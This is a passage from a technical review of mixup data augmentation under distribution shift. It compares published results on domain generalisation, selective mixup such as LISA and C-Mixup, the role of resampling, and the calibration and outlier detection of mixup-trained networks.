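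The gain on Terra Incognita disappears under the other two selection rules, so it is weak evidence that mixup helps with new cameras. The choice of rule had a much larger effect, changing ERM's accuracy on this dataset by up to 6.5 points. A paper that used test data to tune its own method but not its baseline could therefore report a large improvement that came entirely from this difference in selection.

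Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing networks with the same rule for every method within a dataset. They used a separate set of unseen cameras for iWildCam, a separate unseen hospital for Camelyon17, and spare recordings from the training microphones for BirdCalls.

Gao and colleagues' baselines are still not interchangeable with those in other papers. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) reports 70.8% accuracy on Camelyon17's new hospital for plain ERM and 82.0% for ERM with colour jitter. Gao and colleagues got 69.4% with mixup, which is lower than both.

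### Pretrained networks

Pretraining can make a much larger difference than mixup. Gao and colleagues trained their Camelyon17 networks from scratch, but they also fine-tuned CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions. Without augmentation, CLIP scored 96.0% on the new hospital and 43.5 macro F1 on new cameras. The targeted augmentations raised these to 97.1% and 45.5. They report no results for CLIP with mixup, but on Camelyon17 mixup could have added at most 4 points.

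How much a given kind of pretraining helps depends on the shift. In *Connect Later*, pretraining on unlabelled images raised accuracy on the new hospital from 65.2% to 91.4%, but macro F1 on new cameras only from 30.4 to 31.2.

*Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) extended DomainBed to 30 methods and three sets of tissue images. Nearly all of the networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, and each hospital or tumour type served in turn as the unseen domain. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. The task in MIDOG22 is to recognise dividing cells, and the task in HISTOPANTUM is to find tumours in four organs.

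| Training | Camelyon17 | MIDOG22 | HISTOPANTUM | Average | Average with less data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
| Mixup between domains | 94.5 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 83.2 | 80.4 |
| Stain augmentation | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 82.7 |
| Pretraining on tissue images | 95.2 | 76.1 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 85.4 |

Mixup's small advantage comes entirely from HISTOPANTUM, and it becomes a 1.5-point deficit with smaller training sets. Tissue pretraining has an unfair advantage on HISTOPANTUM because the pretraining images came from the same archive.

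Stain augmentation beat ERM by only 0.7 points on Camelyon17, compared with about 25 points for stain jitter in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The smaller gain was measured on pretrained ResNet-50s trained on data from four hospitals instead of three, and even the ERM runs used simple augmentations. This stronger set-up may avoid much of the problem that stain jitter solved for Gao and colleagues' network, which was trained from scratch. Any gain from mixup in their experiments could shrink for the same reason.

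Colour changes also helped more than mixup in a more recent pathology experiment. In *Foundation Model-Driven Classification of Atypical Mitotic Figures with Domain-Aware Training Strategies* (2025), Giedziun, Sołtysik and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish normal from abnormal cell division. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 0.602 without augmentation. Standard mixup added 0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.017 across five splits of the data, while colour changes added 0.054. These splits did not hold out whole laboratories, so the result is weak evidence about new sites. The team's final system combined mixup with a large network pretrained on tissue images. They tested it on unseen domains but did not report results for a version without mixup.

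### Manifold mixup at new sites

There is little evidence on how manifold mixup performs under shifts of this kind. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and neither DomainBed's first release nor the pathology benchmark includes it. In *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization*, Peng and Pan (2022) ran it with a pretrained ResNet-50 on five DomainBed datasets, as a baseline for their own method. The table gives percentage accuracy on unseen domains.

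| Training | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| Mixup | 84.6 | 77.4 | 68.1 | 47.9 | 39.2 | 63.4 |
| Manifold mixup | 86.2 | 76.7 | 67.3 | 48.8 | 41.2 | 64.0 |

Manifold mixup did best on Terra Incognita, the only one of the five datasets with new camera sites, but the uncertainty there is 2.1 points for manifold mixup and 1.8 for ERM. The comparison is also uneven, because Peng and Pan ran manifold mixup themselves, with α = 0.2, but took the figures for ERM and mixup from earlier publications. ERM's accuracy on Terra Incognita was 47.2% in the original DomainBed paper and is 46.1% here, so results can differ by about a point without any change of method. Manifold mixup's average lead over ERM is smaller than that, at 0.7 points.

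*Data-Efficient Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for Unimproved Roads* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. The network labelled points in three-dimensional scans of rough roads and was scored on the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. Manifold mixup raised the score by about one point during pretraining on other data. After fine-tuning on the target roads, however, the network scored 46.8% with manifold mixup and 51.8% without it. The paper tentatively attributes this to manifold mixup constraining the final layers too much for them to adapt to the new data.

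## Does it matter which examples are mixed?

Ordinary mixup pairs examples at random, which leaves any correlation between a site and a label as strong as before. Selective mixup mixes only chosen pairs, and some choices remove the correlation. Selective mixup has produced large gains on data with rare groups. Later experiments traced much of the gain to a side effect of choosing pairs. It changes how often the network sees each class and domain, which can help even without mixing.

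### LISA's two rules

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, introduced a method called LISA, which has two rules for choosing pairs:

- Mix two examples of the same class from different domains. The label stays the same.
- Mix two examples of different classes from the same domain. The label changes with the mixing weight λ.

For each batch, LISA picks one of the rules at random, with a probability that the user sets.

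Coloured MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, shows how the rules work. The classes are low digits (0 to 4) and high digits (5 to 9), and the domain is the digit's colour. In the training set, 80% of low digits are green and 80% of high digits are red, so a network can guess the class from the colour. The test set reverses this link.

The first rule might mix a green 2 with a red 3, which gives a low digit that is partly green and partly red. Mixed high digits also combine one green and one red picture, so their colours vary in the same way, and colour no longer predicts the class. The second rule might mix a green 2 with a green 7. The picture stays green whatever the value of λ, while the label can be anywhere between low and high. The average label is half low and half high for both green and red pictures, so colour doesn't predict the class here either.

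Yao and colleagues prove that, for least-squares regression with enough data, LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM or ordinary mixup. The result holds if domain and label are strongly linked and the difference between the classes is the same in every domain.

Words can't be averaged like pixels, so for text, LISA mixes the representations that a pretrained BERT language model computes, which is a form of manifold mixup. On several image datasets, LISA uses CutMix instead of blending pixels.

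### Results on rare groups

Yao and colleagues first tested LISA on subpopulation shift, where every group (a combination of class and domain) appears in training but some are rare. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and 184 show a landbird on water. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. They also used CivilComments, the online comment dataset from WILDS.

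The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. Reweighting means giving more weight to examples from small groups.

| Training | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Reweighting | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary mixup | 3.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Ordinary mixup with reweighting | 71.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
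| Mixup within each group, with reweighting | 71.6 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 69.3 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

LISA improved greatly on ERM, but reweighting alone achieved 80% to 95% of that gain. On Waterbirds, LISA beat reweighting by 1.2 points, about one standard deviation between runs. Ordinary mixup did worse than ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA. LISA beat the better of the two combinations of mixup and reweighting on every dataset, by 1.3 to 3.3 points, so its choice of pairs may also help. However, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% with ERM to 91.8% with LISA.

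Coloured MNIST is not a case of covariate shift, because P(y | x) changes between training and test. A quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong, so in training a digit's colour predicts its label slightly better than its shape does. A red low digit has the label "high" 57% of the time in the training set but only 4% in the test set. An ERM network that learned the training distribution perfectly would predict from colour whenever colour and shape disagree, which explains its score of zero. A network that uses only shape can reach about 75%, and LISA came close to that.

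To check whether LISA's predictions still depended on colour, Yao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess each digit's colour from the network's outputs. The classifier was right 83% of the time for networks trained with ERM, 92% with ordinary mixup and 58% with LISA. They did not report this measure for reweighting.

### Results on new domains

The same team also tested LISA on domains that were absent from training, which is closer to covariate shift. The test data include satellite images from later years (FMoW), cell images from new laboratory batches (RxRx1), reviews by new customers (Amazon), and images of cats and dogs in unfamiliar surroundings (MetaShift). The measures are average accuracy for Camelyon17 and RxRx1, worst-group accuracy for FMoW and MetaShift, and the 10th-percentile customer's accuracy for Amazon.

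| Training | Camelyon17 | FMoW | RxRx1 | Amazon | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 | 32.8 | 29.9 | 53.8 | 52.1 |
| Random pairs | 71.2 | 34.2 | 26.5 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| LISA | 77.1 | 35.5 | 31.9 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

LISA's gains here were much smaller, except on Camelyon17, where accuracy again varied widely between runs. Gao and colleagues also found that LISA beat ordinary mixup at new sites. On MetaShift, LISA's lead over ERM grew from 1.2 to 4.3 points as the test surroundings became less like those in training.

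LISA used only its same-class rule on these five datasets. On Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, it mixed any two examples of the same class, regardless of domain, because this worked best. In Camelyon17, tumours are almost equally common at every training hospital (the association between hospital and label is 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1), so any gain at the new hospital can't come from breaking a link between hospital and label. The image experiments also used CutMix for both random pairs and LISA, so they are not evidence about blending pixels.

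### C-Mixup: pairing similar targets

Regression targets are numbers, so there are no classes to match. *C-Mixup* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes mixing examples whose targets are close. One of its tasks is predicting an object's angle from an image. Ordinary mixup might average views at 0° and 180° and label the result 90°, although the blended image looks nothing like a view at 90°.

For an example with target yᵢ, C-Mixup picks a partner with target yⱼ with probability proportional to

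exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where the bandwidth σ controls how close the targets must be. If σ is 10°, an object at 50° is about 80 times as likely to be paired with one at 55° as with one at 80°. The method then averages inputs and targets as usual. It doesn't need domain labels.

The paper includes a theorem about covariate shift. It considers a linear model in which some features are stable and determine the target, apart from a little noise. Other features are irrelevant to the target, and their distribution changes at test time. The main assumptions are:

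- The training data come from two domains in matched pairs. The stable features of each pair are almost identical, and the irrelevant ones have opposite signs.
- The features vary much more than the noise.
- There are more training examples than stable features, but fewer than the square of that number.
- The model is ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, with a penalty inside a certain range.
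- The bandwidth is small compared with the gaps between the targets of unmatched examples.

For large enough samples, C-Mixup then has a lower expected squared error, with high probability, than ordinary mixup or pairing by similar inputs.

The reason is simple if the noise is negligible. Write z for the stable features and a for the irrelevant ones. Matched examples have nearly the same target, so C-Mixup tends to pair them, and their mix is

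λ(z, a) + (1 − λ)(z, −a) = (z, (2λ − 1)a).

The stable features and the target don't change, but the irrelevant features shrink, to 40% of their original size when λ = 0.7. This gives the model less opportunity to rely on them.

These assumptions strongly favour C-Mixup because they give every example a partner that cancels its irrelevant features, and data from real hospitals doesn't come in such pairs. The theorem also doesn't compare C-Mixup with ERM, so it doesn't prove that C-Mixup is better than ordinary training. In experiments, Yao and colleagues report a 5.82% improvement in robustness to distribution shift over the best earlier method.

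### Choosing pairs changes the training data

LISA might succeed because it balances the groups. In the original LISA paper, Yao and colleagues gave every group the same number of training examples and found that LISA did no better than ERM. It scored 87.1% on Waterbirds, against 88.1% for ERM. They concluded that LISA works by removing spurious correlations, such as the one between bird and background, but balancing the groups would also explain the result.

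Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) stated this alternative explicitly in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*. Selective mixup draws the first example of each pair from the whole dataset and the second only from examples that satisfy a rule. This restriction changes how often each class appears.

Waterbirds has 77% landbirds and 23% waterbirds. Suppose the rule requires different classes. The first examples are 77% landbirds, so 77% of their partners are waterbirds. The proportions over both halves of the pairs are

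- landbirds: (77% + 23%) / 2 = 50%
- waterbirds: (23% + 77%) / 2 = 50%.

Any other split between two classes also becomes 50/50. Training on equal numbers of each class is an old remedy for label shift and doesn't require mixing.

With more than two classes, the rule brings the proportions closer together without making them equal. Teney and colleagues prove this using a formula that holds when the partner is equally likely to come from any of the other classes. If the classes have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, their shares among the partners are then 20%, 35% and 45%, and the combined shares are 40%, 32.5% and 27.5%. A rule that only requires partners to come from the same class leaves the class shares unchanged. C-Mixup should have little effect on the distribution of targets if σ is small, because partners then have similar targets.

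Rules that use domains to choose which examples to mix also change how common each group is. The table shows the percentage shares for Waterbirds, calculated from the number of training images in each group.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 73 | 4 | 1 | 22 |
| Different class | 47.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
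| Same class, different background (LISA's first rule) | 38 | 38 | 12 | 12 |
| Different class, same background (LISA's second rule) | 37 | 13 | 37 | 13 |

Pairing different classes balances the classes, but 95% of waterbirds are still on water. Both of LISA's rules remove the link between bird and background, but only the second also balances the classes. In LISA's subpopulation experiments, the code also drew a batch from every group at each training step.

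### Using the pairs without mixing them

To separate the two effects, Teney and colleagues ran a control that earlier studies had left out. They selected pairs by the same rules but put both examples into the batch unmixed, then dropped half the examples at random to keep the batch size the same. Any difference from ERM must then come from resampling, the change in how often each example appears. They tested many pairing rules on five datasets, with nine runs for most settings.

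On Waterbirds, the best rule paired examples of different classes on the same background. It matched the worst-group accuracy of plain resampling with equal shares for all four groups to within a small margin. The rules ranked similarly whether or not the paired examples were mixed. Ordinary mixup did worse than ERM. Teney and colleagues conclude that the best form of selective mixup succeeds on this dataset entirely because of resampling.

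On Yearbook, where the task is to classify school portraits as male or female, mixing portraits of the same class was clearly better than ERM, while ordinary mixup was slightly worse. The training portraits date from 1930 to 1970 and the test portraits from later decades, so the data has covariate shift from changing fashions and photographs, and the class proportions change too. Mixing within a class doesn't alter the training class proportions, so the gain must come from the mixing itself. Combining same-class mixing with equal sampling of the classes gave the best result.

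Yearbook belongs to Wild-Time, a collection of datasets in which the test data are from later years than the training data. Two other Wild-Time datasets gave mixed results:

- The arXiv task is to assign research papers to 172 categories from their titles. Every pairing rule beat ERM even without mixing, and mixing added a further gain of roughly constant size. Sampling all categories equally did very badly, because the real test set is far from uniform.
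- The MIMIC-Readmission task is to predict from hospital records whether a patient will return within 15 days. Ordinary mixup and equal class sampling each helped a little. Once the batches had the right class balance, mixing made almost no difference.

On CivilComments, a case of subpopulation shift, the best pairing rule worked better without mixing. No version of selective mixup beat plain resampling that gave every combination of class and topic an equal share. Teney and colleagues nevertheless list this dataset in their conclusion among those where mixing is useful, which fits poorly with their result for the best rule.

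Resampling worked well in these experiments, even though Byrd and Lipton had found that the effect of weighting fades during training. One possible reason is that Teney and colleagues kept each network from the point in training where it did best on validation data. In their main experiments on Waterbirds and CivilComments, they also trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network, and a linear classifier is too simple to memorise all the training data. They found similar results when they trained the whole network.

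In the 2023 version of their paper, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad attributed "much of the improvements" in earlier work to resampling. They changed "much" to "some" in the final version (2024). The softer claim fits the results better, since mixing clearly helped on Yearbook and arXiv.

### When balancing does harm

Resampling towards equal shares helps only if the test data are more balanced than the training data. Teney and colleagues found this pattern in all five datasets. In MIMIC-Readmission, for example, the larger class makes up 78% of the training data but 67% of the test data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the balance comes from the measure, worst-group accuracy, which gives a rare group as much importance as a common one.

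They tested the explanation by reversing Yearbook, so that networks trained on the later portraits and classified the earlier ones. This made the class proportions less equal in the test data than in the training data. As predicted, the methods that had improved accuracy on the original task now reduced it.

Teney and colleagues chose five datasets on which selective mixup had already succeeded, so their results don't show how often balancing would help in practice. If a hospital's tumour rate fell from 23% to 5%, a network trained on equal classes would, other things being equal, perform worse there than one trained on the original proportions.

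Balancing can make rare backgrounds more common but, like any reweighting, it can't add a stain colour that no training hospital used. The large gains on Waterbirds are therefore evidence about subpopulation shift, but only weak evidence about new hospitals. The same-class result on Yearbook is more relevant, though it comes from one small network on one dataset.

### The response and later work

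Yao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Teney and colleagues write that they found problems in the code of several earlier papers, including unexplained constants in LISA's, and could not resolve them with the authors "despite multiple requests". They corrected the problems and reran every method, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the published ones.

A later benchmark supports the resampling explanation. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied text classifiers trained on data from two sources, such as two sets of clinical notes. In training, the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test set reversed this. The overall share of each source and each label stayed the same. The test set contained no new kind of text, so this resembles subpopulation shift more than covariate shift.

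The team tuned each method separately and ran it five times on each dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Upsampling repeats examples from small groups, and downsampling discards examples from large ones.

| Training | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| Ordinary mixup | 84 | 37 | 52 | 58 |
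| LISA | 87 | 42 | 56 | 62 |
| Upsampling | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| Downsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

LISA did better than ordinary mixup but no better than balancing the data. Tan and colleagues note that methods with balanced sampling, including LISA, consistently did better than those without it. On three further datasets, where the groups differed by sex, race or genre of text, LISA did about as well as downsampling.

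*Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) extends selective mixup to exams that choose each question according to the examinee's earlier answers. Of three ways to choose pairs, one gave consistent improvements and the other two helped only in some cases. The method also brought the proportions of easy and hard questions closer to those of a fairer reference set. Either mixing or resampling could produce that effect, so training on the same pairs without mixing them would be a useful control here too.

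## Can the confidence of a mixup-trained network be trusted after a shift?

The confidence of a mixup-trained network can be trusted only to a limited extent after a shift. On corrupted images, a network's confidence is usually closer to its accuracy if it was trained with mixup. But strong mixing tends to make networks underconfident on ordinary images, and in most tests mixup made semantic outliers harder to detect.

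### The early claim

Thulasidasan and colleagues (2019) argued in *On Mixup Training* that mixup improves calibration and reduces overconfidence on unfamiliar data, partly because mixed labels don't reward extreme confidence.

One experiment tested whether the labels matter by mixing images as usual but giving each mixture the full label of whichever image had the larger share. This did not improve calibration the way full mixup did, so the benefit depends on the softened labels.

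Calibration depends partly on the mixing strength α. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.3% with ordinary training, 1.9% with α = 0.4 and 10% with α = 1, where the network was underconfident. Calibration was less consistent with manifold mixup. On CIFAR-100, the same architecture had an ECE of 22% after 200 epochs of manifold mixup, compared with 4.7% for input mixup. Training with manifold mixup for 2,000 epochs reduced its ECE to 6%.

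Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a VGG-16, an older image network, on the ten classes of STL-10. They then tested outlier detection with random noise and ImageNet pictures of other classes. Mixup with α = 0.4 raised AUROC from 73.3% to 95.9% on the noise and from 80.6% to 83.3% on the pictures.

Another experiment added increasing amounts of random noise to real images, which moves them out of the convex hull of the training data. The ordinary network first lost confidence and then regained it as the images became less recognisable. The mixup network's confidence fell gradually, roughly in step with its accuracy. This is evidence of better behaviour outside the hull, but only for one network and one kind of change.

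### Worse detection of outliers

Pinto and colleagues found the opposite effect on outliers when they tested mixup as a baseline for RegMixup. The table gives AUROC in per cent for a 28-layer wide ResNet, averaged over five runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Training data | Outliers | ERM | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 83.17 | 89.63 |
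| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.00 | 87.53 | 96.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.44 | 84.02 | 90.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.06 | 78.37 | 81.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.68 | 78.68 | 89.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 80.99 | 80.61 | 83.13 |

When trained with mixup, the CIFAR-10 network ranked a random image of a house number as less unusual than a random CIFAR-10 image about 12% of the time, three times as often as with ordinary training (ERM). Yet it was also 5 points more accurate on corrupted images. A 50-layer ResNet showed a similar pattern, with mixup below ERM in five of six comparisons.

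The proposed cause is that mixup raises uncertainty on every input. The mixing weight λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network rarely trains on an unmixed image with its full label. It therefore learns to make less confident predictions, even on clean images of familiar classes.

Researchers blended 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, using 20 mixing weights for each pair, and measured the entropy of each network's predictions. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over several classes. The ordinary network had low entropy at almost every weight. The mixup network had higher entropy at nearly all of them, including those that left one image almost intact.

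The drop in AUROC means that confidence on familiar images must have fallen closer to confidence on outliers, so that the two overlap more. Greater uncertainty alone would not lower AUROC, which depends only on how inputs rank and would stay the same if mixup lowered every confidence score by 0.1. The entropy measurements are consistent with more overlap, but they cover only mixtures of CIFAR-10 images, not actual outliers.

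Mixing strength does not explain why Pinto and colleagues disagree with Thulasidasan and colleagues, since they used similar values of α (0.3 and 0.4 respectively). The detection score probably doesn't either. Pinto and colleagues scored most methods by a measure based on the network's raw outputs, but they used entropy for mixup because the other measure made its results worse. The two studies used different architectures, training data and outliers, and Pinto and colleagues did not include random noise. Mixup may well help a network detect noise but make it worse at detecting unfamiliar photographs. For photographs, Pinto and colleagues' 12 comparisons on two architectures are stronger evidence than Thulasidasan and colleagues' single comparison on a VGG-16.

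### RegMixup

For each training example, RegMixup minimises

ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + η ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), ỹᵢ).

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the unmixed example, and the second is the loss on a mixture of that example and another. η is the weight on the second term. Pinto and colleagues used η = 1, which weights both terms equally.

Because RegMixup also trains on unmixed images, it works best with strong mixing (α = 20 on CIFAR-10, and 10 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). At such values, ordinary mixup trains almost entirely on heavy blends, which look unlike any test image. On ImageNet, raising ordinary mixup's α from 0.1 to 20 lowered validation accuracy by about 5.6 points.

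A RegMixup network learns to be confident on clean images and to split its confidence almost evenly between the two classes in a heavy blend. Pinto and colleagues suggest that these blends act as imitation outliers. They measured low entropy in the network's predictions near the original images and high entropy everywhere between them.

RegMixup beat ordinary training (ERM) in all 12 comparisons on the CIFAR networks, though often by little. On SVHN, the CIFAR-10 network trained with RegMixup had an AUROC of 96.72%, only 0.7 points above ERM, and an ensemble of five ERM networks reached 97.53%. The largest gain was almost 10 points, for the CIFAR-100 network on SVHN. On ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside ImageNet's classes, none of the three methods did much better than chance. AUROC was 56.0% for ERM, 55.5% for mixup and 57.1% for RegMixup.

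### Calibration on clean and corrupted images

Hu and colleagues also measured the calibration of the networks they tested for accuracy on corrupted images. Their results suggest that mixup replaces one calibration problem with another. The table gives ECE in per cent for the 18-layer ResNet, with and without a penalty they add to the loss.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, with penalty | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C, with penalty |
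|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 3.34 | – | 17.56 | – |
| Input mixup (α = 1) | 14.03 | 7.54 | 12.44 | 7.25 |
| Manifold mixup (α = 2) | 17.44 | 9.44 | 15.11 | 10.68 |
| NoisyMix (α = 1) | 20.23 | 8.49 | 20.76 | 7.77 |

Input mixup quadrupled the expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images but reduced it by 5 points on corrupted ones. The reduction could occur even if the network's confidence didn't respond to the corruption, because underconfidence on clean images can cancel out part of the overconfidence that corruption causes. For example, a network with a confidence of 0.816 on every image would have an ECE of 14.0% with input mixup's accuracy of 95.6% on clean images, but only 2.3% with its accuracy of 79.3% on corrupted images.

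NoisyMix, which adds noise and AugMix's altered images to manifold mixup, fits this account. It is almost as accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images as on clean ones, so there is little overconfidence to cancel, and its ECE is about 20% on both.

Strong mixing causes much of the miscalibration. In a separate set of runs, input mixup with α = 1 had an ECE of 14.7% on clean images and 12.6% on corrupted ones. Lowering α to 0.2 reduced these to 2.5% and 10.1%, but also reduced accuracy on corrupted images by about 2 points. NoisyMix with α = 0.2 had an ECE of 4.5% on clean images and 4.2% on corrupted ones, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C, its ECE fell from 21.7% to 4.1%, but it lost about 2 points of accuracy.

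### The gradient penalty

The penalty in the table comes from distributionally robust optimisation. This approach minimises the worst average loss over all datasets that lie within a small distance ρ of the training data. The distance measures how far the examples would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. Finding the worst dataset directly is difficult, but for small ρ there is a simple approximation. Moving an input a short distance ρ in the most harmful direction raises its loss by about ρ times the slope of the loss. Hu and colleagues therefore minimise

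average loss + ρ · ((1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ℓᵢ‖^q)^(1/q),

where ∇ℓᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the input, and q determines how much the steepest examples count. They apply the formula to the mixed examples, so the penalty works alongside mixup, manifold mixup or NoisyMix.

The penalty lowered ECE on corrupted images in all 12 comparisons, which covered three mixing methods, two architectures and two datasets. For manifold mixup in the 18-layer ResNet, ECE fell from 15.1% to 10.7% on CIFAR-10-C but only from 12.7% to 11.3% on CIFAR-100-C.

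It is less clear why the penalty works. With input mixup, ECE on clean CIFAR-10 stayed between 5.8% and 7.5% as the penalty's weight, ρ, varied from 0.0001 to 0.005. If penalising slopes caused the improvement, this fifty-fold change should have mattered more. With input mixup at α = 0.2, the penalty improved calibration on clean images but raised ECE slightly on CIFAR-10-C and by 2 points on CIFAR-100-C. Perhaps the penalty makes networks more confident, which would help only where they are underconfident. However, Hu and colleagues do not report average confidence, and every figure comes from a single training run.

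### Recalibration after training

Comparing networks by raw ECE can be unfair, because underconfidence and overconfidence are both easy to reduce after training. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the network's output scores by a constant T, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. A value above 1 lowers confidence and a value below 1 raises it, without changing the predicted class. For the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, Pinto and colleagues obtained T = 1.32 for ordinary training and T = 0.73 for mixup, so the mixup network was underconfident even with α = 0.3.

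Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, compared mixup with ERM before and after temperature scaling, using four datasets, four sizes of ResNet and three values of α. Mixup had the lower ECE in nearly 60% of cases before scaling, but the higher ECE in nearly 82% afterwards. The disadvantage was more common in larger networks and with stronger mixing.

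One explanation for mixup's poor calibration after temperature scaling is that it softens the labels. Variants that mixed only the labels, or shrank inputs and labels towards their averages, also calibrated poorly after scaling. Variants with one-hot labels calibrated better but lost mixup's advantage in accuracy. Softened labels compress the network's confidence scores, and temperature scaling's single constant can't restore the lost differences between easy and hard images.

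Their remedy makes use of mixup's linearity. It mixes images a and b twice, with different weights, and solves for the output that each would have had alone. With weights of 0.8 and 0.3 on image a, a perfectly linear network would give

f(a) = 1.4 f(0.8a + 0.2b) − 0.4 f(0.3a + 0.7b).

The network then trains on these recovered outputs with the original one-hot labels. In the team's tests, this improved calibration after temperature scaling without losing accuracy.

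The harm from ordinary mixup was often small in absolute terms. For the 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with α = 1, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.94% with mixup and 0.65% with ERM. These results come from unshifted test images.

Theoretical results do not settle the dispute. Zhang et al., in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, prove that mixup improves calibration in certain high-dimensional statistical models, and that the benefit grows with model capacity. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, study overlapping classes, where the same input can belong to more than one class. They prove that temperature scaling of an ERM model works worse as the overlap grows, and that with many classes it becomes no better than random guessing. A modified mixup loss can still calibrate reasonably well. In their experiments, which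 added label noise to create overlap, mixup was much better calibrated than ERM. Benchmarks with nearly unambiguous images may therefore understate mixup's value.

Temperature scaling also depends on held-out data that resemble the test data. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports that temperature scaling improved calibration on ordinary test images but not on out-of-distribution ones, even when mixup was applied only to classes on which the network was overconfident. This restriction was meant for ensembles, which also lower confidence and so make underconfidence worse when combined with ordinary mixup.

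Pinto and colleagues chose T on unshifted images and then measured ECE on shifted ones. The table gives the results in per cent for the wide ResNet on the CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet sets.

| Test set | ERM | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 12.64 | 7.54 | 9.56 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.29 | 4.28 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 9.03 | 7.40 | 6.92 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 9.96 | 10.32 | 7.98 |
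| ImageNet-V2 | 4.17 | 4.34 | 3.41 |
| ImageNet-R | 13.52 | 12.13 | 13.32 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 14.51 | 15.32 | 15.37 |
| ImageNet-A | 44.91 | 44.65 | 41.23 |

Mixup's advantage is clear on CIFAR-10-C but small or absent on most of the other datasets. RegMixup did best on five of the eight datasets. On ImageNet-A, whose images were selected to fool a ResNet-50, every method's confidence differed greatly from its accuracy.

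### Adapting the mixing to each pair

Some of the miscalibration may come from mixing images that are too different. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that pixel blends look so unlike real images that what a network learns about confidence on them does not carry over to real ones. In *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023) derive a lower bound on the probability that a mixed label is wrong, and this bound rises with the distance between the two classes. In their experiments, mixing only the closer half of the possible pairs gave better calibration than mixing only the more distant half.

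Discarding distant pairs would reduce the variety of the training data, so their method keeps every pair and adjusts its mixing strength. It draws the mixing weight from a Beta(τ, τ) distribution with

τ = τ_max exp(−(d − 1) / 2s²),

where d is the squared distance between the two images' hidden representations, divided by the average for the batch. The constant s controls how quickly mixing weakens with distance. With the default values, τ_max = 1 and s = 0.25, a pair at the average distance gets τ = 1. A pair with d = 0.8 gets τ ≈ 5, which makes an even blend likely, while a pair with d = 1.2 gets τ ≈ 0.2, which usually leaves one image almost unchanged.

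The table gives ECE in per cent without temperature scaling. The CIFAR results are for a 101-layer ResNet, averaged over four runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.80 | 31.97 | 24.77 | 35.93 |
| Input mixup | 14.25 | 17.73 | 19.20 | 29.29 |
| Manifold mixup | 14.14 | 16.48 | 19.68 | 30.27 |
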